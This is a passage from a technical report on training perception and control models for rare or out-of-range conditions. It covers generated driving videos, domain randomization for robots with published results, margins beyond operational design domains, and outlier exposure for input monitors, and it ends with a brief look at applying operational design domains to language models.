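Ren and colleagues tested their generated videos on several driving tasks, including finding lane markings in three dimensions. They started with 2,000 real clips and added either generated clips or copies of real clips altered with ordinary image filters to show rain, fog or darkness. The test clips were all real. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed markings and false detections. The best possible score is 1.

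| Training data | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| One filtered clip per two real | 0.548 | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| One generated clip per two real | 0.564 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.575 |
| One generated clip per real clip | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Ordinary filters achieved about half of the improvement, so a developer should compare a generator with them before paying for it. The benefit shrank as real data increased. In fog, generated clips raised the score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips but by only 2.4% with 20,000. Adding more generated clips did not always help. For detecting vehicles with six cameras, precision was 0.333 without generated clips, 0.345 with one for every two real clips and 0.335 with one for every real clip.

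In another test, a model trained on 1,000 real clips plus generated ones performed about as well as one trained on 9,300 real clips. But the generator used maps and boxes from 52,000 other recorded drives, which software had labelled. The comparison therefore mainly shows that generated clips reduce the need for hand labelling, rather than the need to record drives.

The result most relevant to rare cases comes from Ren and colleagues, who studied a network that predicts the car's path. They took real recordings of sharp left turns and of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and generated about 3,000 variations in different weather. These variations made up no more than 2% of the training data. Prediction error fell by 11% in scenes with vulnerable road users and hardly changed across all scenes.

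Other studies are harder to interpret because of their test images. *HG-Lane* (2026) reports that a lane detector's score improved by 21.5% at night and 15% in rain, but the benchmark images came from the same generator as the training images. *FrozenDrive* (2026) tested on real recordings, with 12 scenes for night and 12 for rain. Generated night scenes improved a driving model more than simple image filters did. The researchers excluded scenes that were both dark and rainy to keep the two conditions separate, so the results don't cover rain at night.

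Developers have since begun simulating much rarer events. Waymo (2026) describes a "world model", a generator that produces camera and lidar data and responds to the car's actions. It can simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road, none of which needs to appear in the company's recordings. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely such scenes match real ones.

### Inventing the rare case

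Developers use generative models to produce rare cases that are missing from recorded data, but the models themselves learn from recorded data. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often struggle with extreme weather and accidents because their training data contain so few examples.

If the generator learns only from the team's own thousand night-rain images, its output can't contain more information about night rain than those images do. The output may still make training easier, as augmentation can, but new information has to come from another source, such as broader training. The NVIDIA system builds on a model trained on tens of millions of video clips, followed by 20,000 hours of driving that the company selected for a balance of conditions. Waymo adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general model that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos.

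Another source is someone else's recording of the rare event. Waymo's system can convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulated camera and lidar data, and the company says this gives the most realistic results. *RealWeather* (2026) likewise argues that real videos of bad weather are the most reliable material for teaching a generator to produce it. Using such recordings reduces the problem of scarce real examples but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to film the event.

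A generator's broad knowledge probably helps more with some rare cases than with others. A synthetic image of an elephant may only need the right size and shape to train a car to stop for one. Detecting a pedestrian in rain at night depends on faint differences between a dark coat and a wet road, which vary with the headlights, the lens and the drops on it. A generator trained on night and rain separately has to extrapolate how they combine in the car's camera.

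The team can test the guess only against real night-rain images. If it uses all thousand to adapt the generator, it has none left for an independent check. It could set aside 300, taken from separate drives, before training the generator or choosing a mixing ratio.

### Published procedures for judging synthetic data

Procedures for judging synthetic data have begun to appear, mainly in medicine. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) presents the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator and the PHG Foundation. It is not official guidance, and it covers tables of patient data rather than images. The group calls for fidelity, representativeness and transparency, and distinguishes four levels of reliance, from supplementing a large real data set to using mainly synthetic data. Its most useful questions are about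 circularity, such as whether the synthetic data are independent of the project's other data and how much extrapolation is acceptable.

*How Can I Trust My Fake Data?* (2026), a position paper from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, addresses synthetic data in healthcare. DNV's announcement, *Six steps to achieving trustworthy synthetic data in healthcare* (2026), summarizes the approach. In this approach, developers define the purpose, check the generator's training data and performance, compare the output with real data, validate the final application and record everything on a "synthetic data card". They judge quality by similarity, usefulness, privacy, fairness and environmental impact.

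Neither Reich and colleagues nor DNV's announcement states how closely generated images must match real ones. A general threshold would be hard to justify, because the usual scores are unreliable and the robot in Wei and colleagues' study did slightly worse with perfectly matched images. Setting a threshold for the finished model's performance makes more sense. The team might decide in advance to keep the generated images only if they cut the miss rate on the 300 reserved images by at least five percentage points, without adding false alarms on dry daytime drives.

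The levels of reliance also need adapting, because reliance on synthetic data can vary between conditions. A detector trained on 100,000 real images and 20,000 generated ones appears to belong at the lowest level overall. If all the generated images show night rain, however, they outnumber the real images of that condition by at least 20 to 1, and the detector relies mainly on synthetic data in the condition where it is weakest. A data card should therefore give the numbers of real and synthetic images for each condition group.

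## Randomizing the simulator

Some errors remain even after engineers carefully adjust a simulator to match one robot or camera, and a model can learn to rely on them. In domain randomization, the developer trains the model across many simulators with randomly varied settings, so that the real world falls within the range of variation. The settings may include lighting and texture, which affect what a camera records, or mass, friction and delay, which affect how objects move.

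### The objective

Most research on the method concerns robots that learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The function that chooses the robot's actions is its policy, π. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, look for the policy that maximizes

E_(μ∼ρ) [ E_(τ∼p(τ|π,μ)) [ Σ r(s_t, a_t) ] ], with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1.

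At time step t, s_t is the state of the robot and its surroundings, a_t is the action the policy π takes, and the reward r(s_t, a_t) is a number that scores the result. The return is the sum of the rewards over T steps. The trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and p(τ|π,μ) is the probability of that sequence for a given policy and simulator. μ lists the simulator's settings, such as the mass of each part, and ρ is the distribution from which the developer draws them. E stands for an average, so the formula averages the return over attempts and then over simulators.

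The developer creates the mismatch by choosing ρ. Ordinary training in one simulator is the special case where ρ always produces the same μ. A pedestrian detector takes no actions, so its developer would instead minimize average detection error over rendered images, and μ would include settings such as rainfall and headlight brightness.

### One training run

Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table, and randomized 95 parameters. Each attempt, or episode, began with a random target and a random set of physical properties. The mass of each part of the arm could be anything from a quarter of its default to four times as much, and the table could be 73 to 77 cm high. They drew the masses on a logarithmic scale, so each part was equally likely to be lighter or heavier than its default. If they had drawn evenly between 0.25 and 4 times the default, 80% of parts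 would have been heavier.

The policy then controlled the simulated arm for 100 steps, or about four seconds. Masses and friction stayed the same throughout the episode, while sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. The reward was 0 when the puck was within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise.

After each episode, the training program stored the result and updated the policy using a batch of stored episodes. An untrained arm rarely hits the target, so the program usually replaced the target with a place the puck had reached, which turned a failure into a successful example. During training, a second network estimated future rewards to guide the updates. This network received the true values of μ, but the policy did not, because nobody could supply them on a real robot. Instead, the policy had a memory that it could use to work out how the puck was responding. Training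 took about 100 million simulated steps and eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

### From random textures to random physics

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea of randomizing a simulator to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that developers should completely randomize the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomize the rest.

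*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar approach to vision. Networks were trained to locate simple shapes on a table, using rendered images in which every surface had a random colour, gradient or checkerboard pattern. The lighting also varied, and the camera moved within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box. The textures looked nothing like a real laboratory, but the networks learned to ignore them. On 480 real photographs, they located the shapes to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

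Peng and colleagues showed that randomizing the physics could work too. They tested several policies on the real arm without any further training:

| Policy | Success on the real arm | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Memory, fixed masses for the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| Memory, fixed puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Memory, fixed time between actions | 29% | 17 |
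| Memory, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0% | 10 |

The rise from 0% to 67% is the fair measure of randomization, since neither of those policies had a memory. Memory may account for the further rise to 89%, but with so few attempts this could be chance. More surprisingly, leaving out the random delays cut the success rate by about two thirds, even though they added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to a 40-millisecond step.

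### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing dozens of ranges manually is slow, and OpenAI automated it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training starts in a single simulator that engineers have calibrated to the real hand. A program regularly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the other parameters at random and measures how well the policy performs. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outwards by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and inwards if the average is below a lower one.

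The team compared policies on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times in a row. In ten trials on the real hand, a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successes, and one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide, by the paper's measure. A policy from a longer, larger run with still wider ranges averaged 32.0, although some of that gain may come from the extra training.

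In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges scored slightly higher than the automatic one, 42.5 against 40.5. The simulated test used those same hand-chosen ranges, so it measured performance under conditions the first policy had trained on and did not reveal that it would fail on the real hand. Such ranges can also go out of date quickly. An older policy averaged 18.8 successes in earlier work but only 4.0 when the team retested it, presumably because both the hand and the simulation had changed.

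The same project included a vision network that estimated the position of the cube. Without randomization, its error in the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Random guessing would give an average error of about 126°. With randomization, the error was 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

### Too narrow or too wide

A range that is too narrow may leave out the real value, while one that is too wide forces the policy to cope with situations it will never meet and may make it cautious or imprecise. Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a policy trained on widely varying physics may favour actions that are safe under all the variations, even on a robot that could move faster and more accurately.

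*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot 180 cm tall. The error in the last row is the root-mean-square difference between the commanded and actual forward speeds.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each part, relative to default | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
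| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Communication delay | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
| Forward-speed error | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

Compared with the reference setting, the wide ranges raised the error by about a third and the narrow ones by about 70%. These results appear to come from simulation, because the reference figure is identical to one from a test in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator from the one used for training. The two simulators calculate motion differently, which would also explain why narrow ranges did badly in a test with standard settings. The errors for sideways movement and turning hardly changed, so the best width can depend on the task as well as the robot.

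Randomizing more parameters makes training more extreme, even if each range stays the same. With 95 independent parameters, the chance that at least one takes a value from the most extreme 5% of its range is over 99%, so nearly every simulated robot is unusual in some way. Very wide ranges also slow learning. Policies that OpenAI's team trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges grew with its ability.

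What to vary matters as much as how far to vary it. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 random patches of mountain-bike trail with features such as roots, rocks, jumps and curves. The robot then rode a real trail about a kilometre long at an average of 3.26 m/s. Earlier training on symmetrical terrain, with random speed commands, had taught many skills that the trail didn't require and under-represented the skills it did.

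### Fitting the ranges to measurements

A developer who has recordings from the real system can use them to choose ρ. In offline domain randomization, "offline" means that the developer collects the recordings before training and needs no further trials on the robot. Each recording i contains a state s_i, an action a_i and the next state s′_i. The method chooses the distribution p over simulator settings that maximizes

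Σ_i log E_(μ∼p) [ P_μ(s′_i | s_i, a_i) ],

where P_μ is the probability that a simulator with settings μ gives to the next state. A distribution scores well if its simulators make the recorded movements likely.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version in which p is a bell-shaped distribution with an adjustable centre and spread. They prove that, as recordings accumulate, the centre converges to the true settings and the spread shrinks to zero. In their basic theorem, the probability of a noticeable error tends to zero. They also prove a stronger result, that the estimate converges with probability one, under an extra assumption about how smoothly the likelihood changes with the fitted distribution.

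Both theorems assume that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly. They also require the settings to lie within known limits, the simulator's probabilities to change continuously with its settings, and every recorded movement to have a probability above some minimum. For the basic theorem, the paper relaxes this last condition and allows successive recordings to depend on each other if the process producing them is stable over time.

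Another assumption is that the recordings contain enough information to identify the settings. With simple friction, for example, a puck sliding freely slows down at the same rate whether it is light or heavy. Recordings of free sliding therefore can't reveal its mass, so the developer would also have to record the arm pushing it. When the recordings can't distinguish two settings, Fickinger and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the set of distributions that fit equally well. If no setting matches the real system, the estimate approaches the best fit available, but a policy trained on that fit may still not work.

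The theorems don't specify how many recordings a developer should collect. They also apply to one system with one true set of values. The cars in a fleet have different tyres, loads and cameras, and more measurements will not remove those differences. The developer needs a range that covers the variation between cars as well as the uncertainty about each one.

### How to spend a measurement budget

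Time on a real robot is expensive, so developers need to know how much of it to spend on measurement and how much uncertainty to leave to randomization. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, studied this with a simulated pendulum standing in for the real system. Its true mass and length were 2.0 and 1.5, but the developer's initial guess for both was 1.0. The researchers varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomization from 0 to 50% on either side of the estimate, and trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations.

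Scores are negative, and values closer to zero are better. Without measurement or randomization, the score was −771. Five measurement runs improved it to about −420, ten to −344 and fifty to −337. After any measurement, the best policies were trained at the estimated values with no randomization. The widest randomization lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

Without measurements, even training on a range wide enough to include the true values worked badly, scoring −749. This may be partly because the standard type of policy Rizvi and Tomar used has no memory, so it could not adapt to the pendulum it was controlling. They note that training on wide ranges may also have needed more than the 75,000 steps they allowed. Widening the range did help a policy without measurements when the initial guess was even further from the truth.

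Widening a range takes computing time but no time on the robot, so it takes little away from measurement. For this pendulum, the best choice after measuring was to keep no width at all, but only two values were unknown and the simulator used the same equations as the "real" system. OpenAI's hand had many more uncertain parameters and effects that the simulator did not reproduce, and wider ranges were associated with better results. Lee's advice to measure the important properties first and then randomize over the remaining uncertainty fits both cases.

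### A bound on the sim-to-real gap

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) works out when randomization can succeed without any real data. It defines the sim-to-real gap as the expected return of the best policy for the real world minus that of the policy trained in simulation.

Suppose there are M equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real world, and some policy has a gap of at most C in each. The gap is how far the policy's return falls below the best possible return in that simulator. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average return, so the average gap of the policy it finds is also at most C, and its gaps across all M simulators add up to at most M × C. Because no gap can be negative, the gap in the simulator that matches reality is also at most M × C.

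Chen and colleagues then construct a policy that learns about its surroundings as it acts, and use it to find a value for C. The resulting bound on the gap is

O( D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) ) ),

where H is the number of steps the policy acts for. D is a limit on the average number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other by the best route. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the gap grows but not its actual size. The worst possible gap is H, so the loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√H. If the robot operates for 100 times as long, the bound on its average loss per step falls by a factor of about ten, ignoring the logarithm.

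If every pair of simulators behaves measurably differently in at least one situation, the gap grows much more slowly, at most as the cube of log H. Without this condition, no method can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than √H.

The bound holds only if the real world is among the simulators and training finds the policy with the best average performance across them, which is rarely possible to verify. The policy also needs memory to recognize which simulator it is in. For continuous settings such as friction, there must be a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to reality, and similar simulators must give the policy similar returns. The main term of the bound is then inversely proportional to that chance. If a developer doubles the ranges of ten independent parameters that already include the real values, the chance falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. OpenAI's results show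 that wider ranges can work much better than this worst-case calculation suggests.

For safety, the most restrictive condition is the one on D, which requires that the system can recover from any state. An arm that pushes a puck the wrong way can push it back, but a car can't undo hitting a pedestrian. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible failures, which matter most in a safety-critical system. Chen and colleagues prove that without the condition on D, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

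### Effects missing from the simulator

Randomization can only vary what the simulator models. Varying the streaks in simulated rain, for example, does not add water drops to the lens. Tobin and colleagues list bending parts, slack in gears, wear and the movement of fluids as effects that the physics simulators of the time did not model.

Cha and colleagues explain this limit mathematically for robots. They show that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding turning forces at the robot's joints. The simulator's equations determine which patterns of force these changes can produce. If the difference between simulation and reality follows another pattern, no range of parameters, however wide, can reproduce it.

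To test this, they added springs to the joints of the simulated humanoid, which the training simulator had not included, and commanded it to walk at 0.8 m/s. The three policies trained with ordinary randomization had averaged 0.42 m/s without the springs, but with them two collapsed and the third made no progress.

Their remedy is to add forces computed by a small neural network with random weights. The forces depend on the robot's current state, and the training program draws new weights for every episode. The random forces widen the range of effects that training can cover, but policies trained this way still lost more than half their speed with the springs, averaging 0.36 m/s compared with 0.83 m/s without them.

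On the real robot, both kinds of policy worked about equally well on a laboratory floor. The researchers then fitted different feet, added batteries and had the robot walk on a soft gym mat. The robot fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomization, but crossed the mat with every policy trained with random networks.

### Setting, recording and checking the ranges

The developer should begin with a list of the physical effects that could change the right output, and mark any that the simulator cannot produce. For the pedestrian detector, part of the record might look like this:

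| Setting | Range | Basis | New value drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1–15 mm per hour | Local weather records | For each scene |
| Headlight brightness | 70–110% of a new lamp | Measurements on 20 cars | For each scene |
| Light reflected by a coat | 3–60% | Clothing samples | For each pedestrian |
| Camera exposure | 5–30 ms | Camera logs | For each image |
| Drops on the lens | Not modelled | None | Needs real images |

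Each range should cover both measurement error and the variation expected in use. The record should list the two separately, so that later measurements can narrow the right one, and should also give the shape of each distribution and any dependencies between settings. For example, a camera adjusts its exposure to the light, so drawing exposure and headlight brightness independently would produce many images too dark or too bright for that camera to have recorded.

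Many simulators pause while the policy calculates its next action, but a real robot keeps moving. Lee recommends measuring the whole delay from sensor to motor, including how much it varies, and reproducing it in the simulator.

Before training, the developer can check whether the ranges plausibly include reality. For a robot, the developer can replay the same recorded commands in 100 randomly drawn simulators and compare a measurement, such as the distance travelled, with the real one. For the detector, the measurement could be the contrast between a dark coat and a wet road in a staged scene. If reality were another draw from the same distribution, the real value would be above or below all 100 simulated values only about 2% of the time. A real value outside them therefore suggests that a range is wrong or the simulator is missing an effect.

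The developer can then train with the chosen ranges, narrower ranges and wider ranges, running each version several times and giving each the same amount of computing. Testing the resulting models in a different simulator, as Cha and colleagues did, takes few resources and can reveal reliance on the details of the first. OpenAI's technique of fixing one parameter at an end of its range also works as a test, because it shows which extremes the model cannot handle. If the program widens ranges automatically, the record should include the final ranges and the thresholds that produced them.

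None of these checks replaces a test on the real system, and a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. The 89% success rate on the real arm came from 28 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 98%. The developer should test any conditions that the system will meet in use but the simulator does not model, such as a wet lens or a soft floor, and repeat the tests whenever the hardware or the simulator changes.

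## Adding examples from beyond the operating limits

Developers can take training past the limits of the ODD with wide simulator ranges or with real recordings. How they label the recordings depends on their purpose. Suppose the pedestrian detector's ODD allows up to 15 mm of rain per hour. If the detector should still find people in slightly heavier rain, the team marks every pedestrian in images taken at 15 to 20 mm per hour, as it would in any other image, which gives the detector a margin beyond the limit. If a monitor should recognize conditions in which the car must not rely on the detector, such as snow, the team labels whole images from those conditions "outside", whether or not they show a pedestrian.

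A margin is useful because a car can cross a limit before its sensors register it. If the rain sensor can read 3 mm per hour too low, the detector may be working in rain of 18 mm per hour when the reading is 15. If rainfall can rise by another 2 mm per hour while the car hands control to its driver, the margin should extend to 20 mm per hour. A reviewer can check a figure derived this way.

### Why models are often weakest at the edge of their data

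In the middle of its training range, a model has examples on both sides of a new input. At the edge it has them on one side only. The effect is easiest to calculate for a straight line fitted to n noisy examples. The standard error of the line's prediction at x is

σ · √( 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ),

where σ is the size of the noise and x̄ is the average of the training inputs xᵢ. The second term is zero at the average and grows towards the edges.

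The takeoff model described by Kaakai and colleagues covers Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, where the Mach number is speed relative to the speed of sound. If its output rose in a straight line with speed and the training examples were evenly spread, the standard errors would be as follows, in multiples of σ/√n:

| Speed | Trained on Mach 0–0.4 | Trained on Mach 0–0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mach 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
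| Mach 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| Mach 0.45 | 2.38 | 1.71 |

With the same number of examples, the wider range lowers the error at Mach 0.4 by 28% and raises it in the middle by 6%. Nothing changes at Mach 0, because there are no negative speeds to add. The gain depends on the true relation being a straight line. If it bends above Mach 0.4, the extra examples pull the fitted line away from the correct answers below that speed. Neural networks are more flexible and follow no such simple formula, but they too have training examples on only one side of the edge.

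Real data sets often make the problem worse because they contain few examples near the limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes data on the boundary of an operational design domain as expensive or even impossible to collect. It adds that safety-critical edge cases may differ only slightly from ordinary inputs and still lead a model to recommend an unsafe action.

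### Wider ranges in aviation

EASA lets a learned component's operational design domain (ODD) exceed the whole system's operating domain only "exceptionally", for one or a few parameters, when this improves the model's performance for those parameters. Kaakai and colleagues also allow a wider ODD, for robustness.

In the takeoff example, the aircraft and the learned component could keep their limit of Mach 0.4 while the model's ODD extended to Mach 0.5. If heavy cargo aircraft exceeded Mach 0.4 in service, as they often do, the model would at least have been trained on those speeds.

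Developers cannot add a margin for altitude when they lack the data to cover even the range the component needs. The model's ODD therefore stops at sea level, short of that range. Kaakai and colleagues instead require that the model never receive inputs from outside its ODD, which a simple altitude check can ensure.

Kaakai and colleagues exclude outliers from training, so under their approach takeoffs at Mach 0.45 belong in the training set only if the developer formally widens the model's ODD to include them. Widening the ODD adds work, because EASA expects experts on both the system and its learned component to review the ranges. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that EASA's guidelines also require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the learned component's ODD. If that ODD includes the margin, the developer therefore needs evidence for speeds that the aircraft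 is not supposed to reach.

The volume that examples must cover grows quickly with the number of ranges widened, which is a good reason to widen only a few. Extending a range by 10% of its width at each end makes it 1.2 times as wide. Widening two parameters this way increases the area to cover by 44%. With ten, the volume becomes 6.2 times as large, and only 16% of evenly spread examples would fall inside the original limits.

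EASA's concept paper is early guidance rather than a final rule. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, so a developer who wants to rely on the allowance should check the newer text.

### Training a monitor to refuse inputs

Neural networks often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, reduced this problem by training image classifiers to be unsure about a large, varied collection of unrelated images. Their method, outlier exposure, minimizes

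E[ −log f_y(x) ] + λ · E[ −(1/k) · Σ_c log f_c(x′) ].

Here f_c(x) is the probability the network gives class c, y is the correct class of a normal image x, and k is the number of classes. The first average runs over normal images and the second over sampled outliers x′. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for an outlier if each class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. The weight λ was 0.5 for images, which left accuracy on normal images almost unchanged. After training, a monitor rejects any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold.

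Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on outliers from collections that the networks had not trained on. They set the threshold to catch 95% of these outliers and counted how many normal images the monitor wrongly rejected:

| Normal images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 62.7% | 38.5% |
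| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes, 365 classes | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These are large improvements, but even the best rate in the table would be too high for a car. If 100 of 100,000 camera frames came from outside the ODD, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 9.5% would catch 95 of them and wrongly reject about 9,500 others.

Variety among the training outliers mattered more than their number. The average detection score was 78.5% with outliers from 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Normal images distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorized the noise pattern. A team training a monitor for the pedestrian detector should therefore prefer a mixture of snow, car washes, dirty lenses and other conditions to 50,000 images of snow alone.

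Equal probabilities are a poor target for the pedestrian detector itself. With two classes, every region of a snowy image would get a 50% chance of containing a pedestrian, so a detector that raises an alarm at 2% would raise one everywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest matching the target to the class frequencies when classes are unbalanced. But probabilities of 2% for "pedestrian" and 98% for "background" would look the same as a confident prediction that nobody is there.

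A separate output for "outside" avoids both problems. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detection methods on plant diseases, treats such an output as a rough upper bound on achievable performance when the developer already knows and has labelled the outliers, which it calls a demanding assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues found an extra "reject" class less effective than equal probabilities, but outlier exposure did improve a separate output that estimates the network's confidence, cutting false alarms on the ten-class photographs from 38.7% to 20.8%.

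### Inputs close to the limit

Recent work finds that monitors still struggle with inputs just outside the normal range. Hodge and colleagues list the gap between detecting distant and nearby outliers as an open problem. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that advanced methods improve results substantially on inputs very different from the normal data, but only marginally on inputs that look similar to it. According to *BootOOD* (2025), even carefully chosen training outliers may not reflect the fine distinctions needed to detect these similar inputs.

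Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, detected nearby outliers with over 90% accuracy when given only the names of the outlier classes. But someone still has to think of the names, and Hodge and colleagues warn that such a model's training data may already have included the outliers.

The team may not need a learned monitor for a rain limit. An image taken in 16 mm of rain per hour looks almost the same as one taken in 14 mm, and comparing the rain sensor's reading with the limit is simpler and easier to verify. Learned monitors are more useful for conditions that no sensor measures directly, such as a smeared lens.

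Examples from outside the operating limits can also help to define those limits. Christensen and colleagues construct an ODD from recorded data by placing a bell-shaped region of support around each recorded condition. If the support at a condition known to be outside the ODD exceeds a fixed maximum, the algorithm shrinks the region that contributes most, and repeats this until every such condition is below the maximum. They exclude neural-network detectors because these would need their own training, assurance and ODD.

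### New kinds of outlier

A monitor can also fail on outliers that differ from its training examples. Hodge and colleagues say that models may do well on known outliers but poorly on new ones, and *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias towards the types seen in training. In an experiment reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure improved detection on most test collections but not on handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so unlike natural photographs.

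One cause is that a network can learn to recognize the source of an image instead of what makes it unusual. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes detectors that overfit to differences between data sets in this way. If all the snow images came from another company's camera, the team's monitor might learn to reject images from that camera.

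Taking normal images and training outliers from the same source removes this shortcut but makes the task harder. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers. Standard outlier exposure had a false positive rate of 69% on separate test collections. A newer method lowered this to 64% but was worse than standard outlier exposure at ranking outliers above normal images across all thresholds.

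A monitor therefore needs to be tested on kinds of outliers it has not trained on. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains on distant outliers and tests on nearby ones, then does the reverse. The car's team could train its monitor on snow and dirty lenses and test it on dense fog and very heavy rain, then swap the two groups.

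### What the extra examples cost

Training for rejection can undo the benefit of a margin. In the experiment that included handwritten digits, outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images whose appearance had shifted but whose correct class was the same, which are the images a margin is meant to cover. A team that wants both rejection and a margin should train the monitor separately from the detector, then check that the monitor doesn't reject too many images from inside the ODD.

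Images from beyond the limits also take up model capacity and space in the dataset. If they make up 10% of the team's 100,000 images and teach the detector nothing about conditions inside the ODD, every condition group loses a tenth of its images. On the learning curve used earlier, the miss rate in night rain would rise from 9.5% to about 10%. Images of rain slightly heavier than the limit probably help the detector inside it, so the loss should be smaller for a margin of heavier rain than for snow. *BootOOD* warns that a classifier can become less accurate on normal inputs if it must also accommodate a wide variety of outliers.

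Labels also become less certain. In very heavy rain, two annotators may disagree about whether a dark shape is a person. The rejection label changes at 15 mm of rain per hour, although images just above and below that limit look almost the same, and a sensor error of 3 mm per hour gives many images the wrong label. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection algorithms in which unreliable labels in the training data clearly reduced performance. The team could leave images close to the limit out of the monitor's training set and rely on the rain sensor for those cases.

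Processing errors can also move an outside example into the normal range. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling error that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, so that the model responds at 2,000 feet in a way suited to 20,000. Deliberately collecting data beyond the limits creates more chances for this mistake, so it is worth checking units and ranges before merging that data with data from the normal range.

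### Why a wider training range does not extend the ODD

Once the detector works in 18 mm of rain per hour, the car's owners may be tempted to let it drive in such rain. Hodge and colleagues note that people sometimes use systems outside their ODD on purpose, for example by importing a car designed for American roads into Britain. They accept that a system may operate safely in unfamiliar conditions, but its safety case is based on a particular domain and cannot guarantee safety beyond it.

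The system may operate only within its validated operational design domain (ODD), because training a model on other conditions doesn't show that it learned to handle them. Good detection in 18 mm of rain also doesn't show that the tyres, brakes and radar work well enough in it. Even if the detector found all 100 pedestrians in an independent test, that would show only that its miss rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

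To raise the limit to 20 mm, the team would have to revise the ODD, test the detector across the new range and repeat the safety analysis for the whole car. Until then, the car should begin handing over control at 15 mm, even if the detector still works. If the team raises the limit, the old margin becomes part of normal operation, and the detector needs a new margin beyond 20 mm.

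## Language models trained on situations unlike their use

The developer of a pedestrian detector designed for rain of up to 15 mm per hour knows that 18 mm per hour is beyond the limit. A general-purpose language model has no comparable limit. People use the same model to draft letters, ask about symptoms and change files on company computers, and they keep finding new uses for it.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that the number of possible applications makes the safety of language models intractable to evaluate, and proposed writing an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems within a chosen area of application. That suits a product such as a railway's ticket assistant, but the company that trains the underlying model can't list every product that others will build on it.

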